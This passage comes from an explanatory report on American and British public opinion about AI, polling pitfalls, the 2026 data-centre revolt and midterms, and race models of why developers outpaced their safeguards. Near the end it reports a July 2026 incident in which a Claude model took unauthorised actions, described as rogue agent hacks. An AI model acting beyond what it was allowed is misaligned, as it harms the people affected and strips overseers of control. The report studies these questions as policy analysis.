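Support for rules grew in Britain too. In their 2025 report, *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of people surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

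By 2026, pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality was also widespread. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 37 countries that found this pessimism alongside a mix of concern and excitement about the technology itself. People can thus expect job losses and still be excited about AI, and a single question about harm would miss that excitement.

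### How wording changes the answer

In 2026 polls, the share of American workers who feared for their own jobs ranged from 27% to 41%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 41% and YouGov found 36%, but both asked about reduced hours as well as lost jobs. Quinnipiac (30%) and Gallup (27%) asked about a job becoming obsolete, which is more drastic. Comparing any two of these polls could suggest a trend where none exists.

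Polls on regulation are also hard to compare because their questions differ. Annenberg found that 65% thought the government had done too little, while 26% chose "about the right amount". Quinnipiac asked in March whether the government was doing enough, yes or no, and 74% said no. A few days later, YouGov found 75% support for more regulation, combining "much more" and "somewhat more". Navigator's repeated question shows support rising, but comparing YouGov's 75% in spring with Navigator's 66% in autumn would suggest that it fell.

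How pollsters handle unsure respondents can reverse a comparison between polls. In surveys taken at about the same time, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents and 64% of YouGov's said AI would reduce the number of jobs. But 18% of YouGov's respondents were not sure, while only 5% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting fewer jobs was 74% for Quinnipiac and 78% for YouGov.

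A campaign group can use such effects deliberately. The Politico poll demonstrates them fairly cleanly because it changed one detail. It found that 37% supported a new data centre in their area, but support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Polls on AI safety rarely mention a drawback like this. Quinnipiac did mention slower development when it asked about safety standards, but many of its respondents would welcome that, since most wanted companies to slow down anyway. Their answers might have been different if the question had mentioned higher subscription fees or a delayed medical treatment.

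Most of these pollsters ask about "artificial intelligence" rather than generative AI specifically. The Wisconsin researchers asked about both. They defined AI with examples such as self-driving cars and facial recognition, and generative AI as software that creates new content. Of the same respondents, 49% gave AI one of the top two ratings for risk to society, while 40% gave generative AI one of those ratings. Some of the concern in the other polls is therefore probably about surveillance, weapons or driverless cars, and better safeguards on chatbots would not relieve it.

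Poll results can also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents. NORC selects its panel at random and interviews some members by telephone, while YouGov weights answers from people who have volunteered to take online surveys. Volunteers may be more comfortable with technology than the average adult. The bias does not look large for AI, since 26% of YouGov's respondents and 27% of Quinnipiac's said they never used it. Still, the difference in recruitment is another reason to follow one pollster's question over time instead of combining results from several.

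People can be concerned about AI without feeling that they have much at stake themselves, so even a carefully sampled survey of concern doesn't measure personal stakes. In the Wisconsin survey, 49% rated AI's risk to society as high, while 24% rated the risk to themselves as high. YouGov's respondents were also more pessimistic about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives, which 28% expected to be negative and 31% positive.

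### What people name without prompting

Attention is harder to measure than concern. Researchers often date surges of interest using Google's search data, which are scaled so that the busiest moment in a period scores 100. But most people who search for "ChatGPT" want to use it, so their searches are weak evidence of concern about it. Counts of news stories have a similar weakness, because a story about an AI company's share price counts as much as one about a failed safeguard.

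Polls suggest that most people have heard about AI, but self-reported knowledge of it had not clearly surged by early 2026. Annenberg found at that time that 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about it was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026. Gallup did find a rise in the share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

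An open question, which offers no list of answers, is the best test of whether an issue comes to mind unprompted. In *Most Important Problem*, Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the replies into categories. The category nearest to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", never exceeded 1% between March and September 2026 and rounded to zero in four of those seven months. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

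Some worry about AI could be counted under other categories in Gallup's table. A person who fears losing work to a chatbot may answer "jobs", and one whose electricity bill has gone up may answer "inflation". But the jobs category was also only 1% in September, so it cannot include much worry about AI. The survey's timing is a more serious limitation, because it began on September 1 and does not cover the weeks around the White House accord.

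Navigator's figures for that period show a steep rise. It asks people to choose from a list the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. In December 2025, 7% chose AI, rising to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. No other issue that Navigator tested grew as much in 2026. By October about as many people chose AI as chose crime or taxes, but it was still well behind the leading issues: 61% chose inflation and living costs, 44% chose the economy and jobs, and 41% chose healthcare.

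In the same month, AI was a priority for 16% of Americans in Navigator's poll and about 1% in Gallup's. Navigator prompts people with the issue and lets them choose five priorities, so AI can be somebody's fifth. Gallup asks people to name problems without prompting, and most name one or two. The prompted figure overstates how much AI matters to voters. It is more useful for measuring change, and a tripling within ten months is too large to dismiss as noise.

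Few senior congressional aides expected AI to be a leading issue for voters in November. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, a survey published in April 2026 by Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, 93% of them named inflation among the three issues that would matter most to voters, and 6% named AI or data centres. That was a reasonable reading of the polls at the time, but by October it may have been politically damaging. Public concern about AI was high before then but had little effect, and the reasons for that need a separate explanation.

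### The midterm elections

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 came about a month after Navigator's highest reading, but polls before the vote suggested that AI would have little influence on it. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters told Pew the economy was very important to their vote. Gallup found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Inflation had been the leading issue in YouGov's polls for four years and reached a new high in October (YouGov, 2026, *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*). An AP-NORC survey that asked about AI directly found that it ranked well behind the economy and living costs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

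The results on the day were similar. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so sampling error is not a problem at the national level. All other issues, including immigration, healthcare and AI, shared the remaining 30% or so.

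The best evidence that an AI-related issue affected votes comes from Ohio's Senate race, where data centres were a campaign issue. In its exit poll, CBS News (2026) found that voters who opposed building them in their community backed the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won. But Brown also led among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was in bad shape. Many of those voters may have opposed data centres too and would have chosen him anyway, so the poll cannot show that opposition to data centres caused people to vote for him. Even if data centres did affect votes, those votes were not necessarily about safeguards.

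Opposition to data centres may nonetheless be growing. EconoTimes mentions a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, compared with 49% in Annenberg's survey and 28% in Politico's. Different questions probably explain some of that spread, since Annenberg, for example, recorded 30% as neutral.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs published an essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, about why public interest in a problem surges and then fades even when nobody has solved the problem. He described five stages:

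1. Experts or campaigners worry about a problem that the public ignores.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem settles into a long period of low attention, with occasional revivals.

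The 2023 jump looks like the beginning of Downs's second stage. Over the next two years, some of Gallup's measures softened, as his cycle would suggest, but in Pew's surveys the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited stayed within two points of its 2023 level. These findings don't really conflict, because Downs was writing about interest and Pew asks about feelings. People may have paid less attention while staying about as worried, so a steady level of concern is poor evidence against a cycle of attention.

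Navigator's numbers fit a second surge in 2026, and Downs allowed for revivals. That makes his theory hard to refute. A theory that can accommodate a peak, a decline, a plateau and another peak explains little about why 2026 looked different from 2024. Downs also thought the cycle applied to problems with three features: most people do not suffer from them much, many people benefit from their causes, and they are not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. AI seems to have the first two. The third is doubtful because AI, unlike smog in the 1970s, keeps gaining new abilities. Developers release new models every few weeks, and each one gives journalists something new to write about.

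Downs pointed out that institutions created during a surge of public interest often outlast it. His own example was the environment. In September 2026, only 1% of Americans told Gallup that it was the country's most important problem, the same share as for technology. Yet the United States still has the Environmental Protection Agency and the Clean Air Act, both from 1970, when public interest was near its height. Low public attention therefore doesn't prevent oversight if legislators have already acted, but it makes new oversight much harder to start.

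By that reasoning, Congress missed an opportunity in 2023 and had another in the autumn of 2026. The polls stop in early November, so they can't show how long the second one will last. If Navigator's figure for AI falls back towards 7% in 2027 while Pew's stays near 50%, that would be the pattern Downs described. If Navigator's figure stays above 20% through a year without a national election, politicians will have an issue that people both worry about and remember.

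## Why did concern not become political pressure sooner?

Half of American adults were already more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, but politicians could ignore them with little political risk until 2026. There are four common explanations. Voters cared more about prices, jobs and health care. The people who would gain from oversight were too numerous and scattered to organise. Neither party had adopted the issue, and the gravest risks seemed abstract and far off. All four could be true, but they predict slightly different things, and the revolt against data centres in 2026 helps to distinguish between them.

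### Low priority

Concern about AI may not have become political pressure sooner because people ranked other problems above it. Polls fit this explanation, and not only in the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

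AI's low rank among voters' concerns explains why voters did not force politicians to act, but politicians also pass laws that hardly any voter has asked for. Governments closely regulate aircraft maintenance, for example, though few people would name it among their country's main problems. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome when the public isn't paying attention. The low rank therefore left the decision to legislators and whoever was lobbying them, but it doesn't explain why legislators decided as they did.

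### Scattered gains and concentrated costs

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group may do nothing to get something all its members want. If a law makes AI models safer, everybody benefits, including people who didn't help get it passed. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. The temptation is stronger in larger groups, because one person's effort makes less difference.

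Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing law would be worth $50 to each of 200 million adults and would cost five developers $200 million each. The public would gain $10 billion and the developers would lose $1 billion, so the law looks worthwhile. But a citizen who spends an evening campaigning for it might raise its chances by only one in a million, so she would gain a two-hundredth of a cent on average. A developer that spends $2 million to cut the law's chances by five percentage points saves $10 million on average. The developer will therefore lobby and the citizen won't campaign, although citizens together have ten times as much at stake as the developers.

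The political scientist James Q. Wilson considered who bears the burden of a policy as well as who benefits from it. He distinguished four kinds of politics, shown here with examples from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| | Many people bear the costs | A few bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people benefit** | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
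| **A few benefit** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) |

In Wilson's scheme, a duty to test frontier models would be entrepreneurial politics, since everyone would gain a little safety and a few developers would pay. Such laws usually need someone to act for an unorganised public. Scott Wiener, who introduced a second frontier bill in California after the governor vetoed his first, is a fair example. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes the scheme as a classification of policy changes, so different AI bills can belong in different categories. A federal law that overrode state AI rules without replacing them would be client politics, because a few developers would benefit and everyone would bear the risk.

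If this explanation is right, pressure should appear first among people who bear a large, identifiable share of some harm, while the general public stays quiet. But the scheme is not a robust theory for predicting outcomes, as *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* cautions. It also allows for the public to win sometimes. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson*, entrepreneurial politics was unexpectedly powerful in the United States between 1966 and 1994. The costs and benefits of testing frontier models were distributed in much the same way in 2023 as in 2026, so their distribution can explain a long delay but not why it might end. Ending it would take some other change, such as a change in how people perceive the costs, which is what Wilson's categories depend on.

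### No party to reward

Voters can reward a party for its position on AI only if they know what that position is. If voters associated the issue with neither party, they should see little difference between the two, and AI should begin to affect how people vote once one party takes a clear position.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans in early 2026 whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled eight issues better or worse than President Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the highest share for any of the eight. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 22% gave that answer, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, said either party could benefit if it convinced the public that it had the right approach.

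But most partisans had already taken sides on AI regulation. Among Democrats, 73% thought Harris would have done better, compared with 8% of Republicans. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but the gaps for immigration, inflation and the economy were only about ten points wider. Many respondents were probably simply naming the politician they preferred, so their answers are weak evidence of what they expected from either party in Congress.

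Agreement across party lines may have hindered political pressure as much as confusion did. In the same survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. A candidate gains little by promising what most of the other party's voters also want, unless the opponent refuses to promise it.

In Germany, opinion on AI regulation followed political lines much earlier. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political leanings and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The study did not measure whether these views put pressure on German politicians.

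### Abstract and distant risks

The gravest risk in this debate is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or something comparably permanent. If the public stayed quiet because the risks seemed remote, messages about extinction should move people less than messages about everyday harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues think this is the main obstacle and give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death, and reminders of it make them cling to what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These findings come from general psychology and are not specific to AI.

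The 1983 film *The Day After* affected public opinion about nuclear war, even though nuclear war is also an existential threat. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this was possible because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, lack of experience discourages people from engaging with a threat more than the size of the disaster does.

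To test their view, they surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. On average, respondents found the messages about jobs most compelling, followed by those about children. The three messages about children scored very similarly, so the topic seems to be compelling however campaigners phrase it. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

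Only three messages represented each theme, so one message could greatly affect the average. The average for mental health was well below zero mostly because of one message, about a chatbot that had been "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality. Poor wording could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way. The method also measures only how compelling the messages are relative to one another, so even the top message might not persuade anyone to call a legislator. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to look for an effective message, but no obvious reason to favour one about jobs over one about extinction.

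A small study at Harvard suggests that people will take the abstract argument seriously if they give it an hour. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

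Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved by only one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Estimates moved most among newcomers, with nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and the other eight did not change theirs.

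The listeners had chosen to attend an evening event about the end of the world. Their median answer at the start was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group, one of the two authors was the speaker, and some listeners may have felt they ought to agree with him. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that people cannot engage with extinction. A national YouGov poll from July 2023, which Kestin and Soares cite, is further evidence against it, since 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither survey measured whether people then acted on their concern, and Trippenbach and colleagues think the problem lies in the step from concern to action.

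### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think warnings about extinction drew attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, which could otherwise have produced pressure earlier. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract people in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Two were in the United States and one was split between the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

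Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. But in the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the drop.

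Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. People seem to accept that extinction would be terrible but doubt that it will happen, which helps explain its low score in the message test.

The experiments recorded opinions just after people had read a few headlines. People can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but legislative committees have limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings weigh against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention shifted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.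 *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes more firmly that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems did not fall and sometimes grew alongside talk of extinction. On present evidence, distraction is a weak explanation for the delay.

### The revolt against data centres

Public opposition to data centres turned into pressure in about a year. In September 2025 a poll by Heatmap found Americans evenly split on them, with 44% in support, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). By May 2026 seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all Americans opposed one strongly, in the Gallup poll that Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, describes. ​

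Elections soon reflected this. In April 2026 voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members who had backed a $6 billion data centre project (Pluribus News, *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*). In May Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, paused new tax breaks for data centres after an independent report put their cost to the state at more than $1 billion in a year. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported his decision in June, found few politicians willing to support a pause or ban on construction. One Democratic candidate told OPB that data centres "weren't on our radar" in August 2025, but developers had since proposed four in his district (*Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*, 2026).

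On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won 40, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports two defeats for that side out of 41, and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports one out of 47, a total that includes five measures on planning procedure that never mention data centres.

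Most results were lopsided. Lundry calculates that the side favouring restrictions won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on the council's decision to rezone about 546 acres for data centres. About 80% voted to overturn it, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Most of these votes were in small places, and many places were fighting a particular project, so the totals are not a representative sample of national opinion. But Lundry also cites a national CBS News exit poll in which 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

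Data centres weaken the idea that AI ranked too low to matter. On 29 October a survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot.ai found that 3% considered data centres the most important issue in their vote, which put them 14th of 15. But a council member can still lose her seat over an issue that almost nobody puts first, if the people it affects get a chance to vote on it.

Voters do not seem to have needed a party to take up the issue first, either. Those in Festus acted before most politicians had picked a side. Democrats followed the voters, and by November they had an advantage on the issue. An exit poll by Hart Research gave them a 21-point lead on it among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), though Climate Power, the group that publicised the poll, campaigns on the same side of the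 argument. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) records that Democrats who opposed data centres also ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

The other two explanations fit this case better. A data centre harms its neighbours far more than anyone else, so they have a reason to organise that Olson's scattered citizens lack. They can also see the building. A Stockton University poll that Lundry cites found more opposition to data centres closer to home. New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. The case can't separate the two explanations, because the harm from a building next door is both concentrated and concrete.

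Building a data centre requires land and often a local decision that residents can challenge at the ballot box. Nobody anywhere gets to vote on whether a company may release a model. This also makes data centres an easier target, and none of the four explanations covers it.

### Is this pressure about AI risk?

In NBC News's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. These answers don't establish a large public demand for action on AI. Lundry describes the item as covering both AI and data centres, while Reason describes it as "AI data centers". If Lundry's version is right, a voter afraid of losing control of AI and a voter annoyed by an electricity bill would have given the same answer.

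People also readily call issues important when asked questions like this. In the same poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living and 74% the war in Iran. TrueDot measured the effect of wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said that data centres had influenced their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably welcome the lower figure, but the 24-point difference is still good evidence that wording affects the answers.

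Opposing a data centre did not necessarily change how people voted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that most Republicans opposed having one nearby and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Reason, which argues that this was a data-centre election, concedes that Democrats who featured the issue in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centres, which meant Democrats could not stand out by opposing them. Democrats may also have used the issue more in races that were already difficult.

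Voters' worries about data centres are mostly local and financial. When TrueDot asked what worried them, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Lundry concludes that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it people could see and vote against. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also stresses utility costs, along with pollution.

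Others think opposition to data centres has more to do with AI. Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August that data centres were "very symbolic of everybody's issues with AI". Some voters do seem to see them that way, since harms from AI, chosen by 15%, tied with grid strain for second place. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who said the same of the data centres themselves. That resentment could easily extend to the companies' other decisions.

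Still, a model's risks do not depend on where its computers are, so someone who opposes data centres because AI is dangerous should oppose them wherever they are built. By that test, at most 40% of the New Jersey voters could have been objecting to AI in general, and the extra 25 points of opposition in their own towns must have come from local concerns. Trump's supporters were also more favourable to AI development than to a data centre nearby. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of those who identify with his MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of home.

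Even if the anger spread from data centres to the models, it might not produce safeguards. The restricting side averaged 79% in votes on a specific project and 78% on outright bans, but only 51% on the five measures that dealt with procedure and did not mention data centres. Its one defeat in Lundry's count came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an outside review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. Five local votes are weak evidence, and large majorities tell pollsters they want independent safety standards for AI. But most proposals for overseeing frontier models consist of tests, audits and published frameworks, which are much more like the rule Harwood rejected than a ban on a building.

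## Why did developers release models faster than they built safeguards?

Weak public pressure left developers fairly free to set their own pace until 2026. Rivalry is the usual explanation for why they released models faster than their own safety work could keep up, even though several of their leaders had warned about AI's dangers for years. A developer that waits for its safeguards may lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor that doesn't wait.

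### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this idea mathematically nine years before ChatGPT. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

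Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster if the team does win, and this added risk equals the size of the cut divided by *n*. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the added risk, at *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), or at total safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with a larger μ, because skipping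 precautions then adds less to a team's chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and μ is 2, meaning the largest possible capability gap counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
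|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this. More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but in this version they make it slightly safer if capability matters enough, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

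In 2013 the three researchers thought that AI teams were in effect ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers today are closer to the situation in the bottom row of the table, because outside testers publish scores for new models, often within days. Knowing how close a rival is gives a team a reason to hurry, but sharing research could reduce that pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that developers would slow down if each published its research findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead.

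The model assumes a single race, whereas real developers release a new AI model every few weeks and can recover from losing a round. It includes no regulator or customers, and precautions can only slow a team down. It also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a rival model in which the risk falls only on the developer that skipped its precautions. Which assumption is better depends on the harm. A lawsuit over a chatbot's advice mostly hurts the company that made it, while a loss of control over a powerful model could hurt everyone. The percentages in the table are therefore useless as forecasts, but the incentive behind them doesn't depend on there being only one race.

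### An example with two developers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers can each be careful or fast. If both are careful, they split the market and each earns 10. If only one is fast, it earns 14 and its careful rival earns 5. If both are fast, they still split the market but have more mistakes to fix, so each earns 9. Each fast developer also adds a 2% chance of an accident that would cost each firm 40 and the rest of society 1,000, which lowers each firm's expected earnings by 0.8.

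| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 10 | 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 |
| **Developer is fast** | 14 − 0.8 = 13.2 | 9 − 1.6 = 7.4 |

Each developer gets 3.2 more by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore choose to be fast, and both end up with 7.4 instead of 10. Neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger. Society does much worse, with an expected loss of 40 that appears in neither firm's accounts.

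Developers would no longer choose a fast release if the expected penalty for it were above 3.2. A regulator that catches half of all fast releases would need to set the fine above 6.4. If the only penalty is damages after an accident, those damages would have to exceed 160, or 16% of the harm to society.

A promise to be careful does not by itself change the payoffs, since either firm still gains 3.2 by breaking it. But real developers compete repeatedly. If one firm breaks the promise and the other responds by going fast too, the first loses 2.6 in every later round, so two rounds of retaliation outweigh its gain. The threat of retaliation works only if each firm can tell whether the other is being careful, which is a good reason to want outside evaluators even when they cannot punish anyone.

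Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could in theory push companies to cut safety spending so far that being first would barely be worthwhile, even with all its advantages.

Gan's model has three developers, each deciding how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, it would take 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of rivalry to match it. The model therefore can't show that developers are racing, but it is more informative about remedies. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow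 down only partially. Making all three use a quarter of their computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the common rule on speed lowers it to 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow a race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

### Signs of commercial pressure

Events after ChatGPT's release fit the two-developer example fairly well. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft introduced one for its search engine, Bing, the next day. Users soon got hostile and bizarre replies from Bing in long conversations, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. Microsoft could have built that safeguard before the launch if longer testing had exposed the problem.

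Anthropic says it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023. Holding Claude back probably lost Anthropic an early lead and delayed competition between developers by a few months at most.

The timing of these launches doesn't prove that rivalry caused them, since several companies may have had similar technology ready at once. Reports about testing are more direct evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that companies often cut planned safety evaluations short when a competitor announces a breakthrough. This claim is plausible, but outsiders rarely know how long a company had planned to test, so they can seldom tell whether it cut testing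 short.

Safety staff have also complained about a lack of resources. In 2024 several researchers resigned from leading developers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they were concerned that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These accounts give one side of a dispute, but the shortage of computing power is a specific complaint, and product teams were competing for the same chips.

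Anthropic later moved resources from products to safeguards. After two incidents in July 2026, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions, the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These decisions show that Anthropic did not always prefer speed, but until the incidents it had thought the engineers' time better spent on products.

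### Clauses about what rivals do

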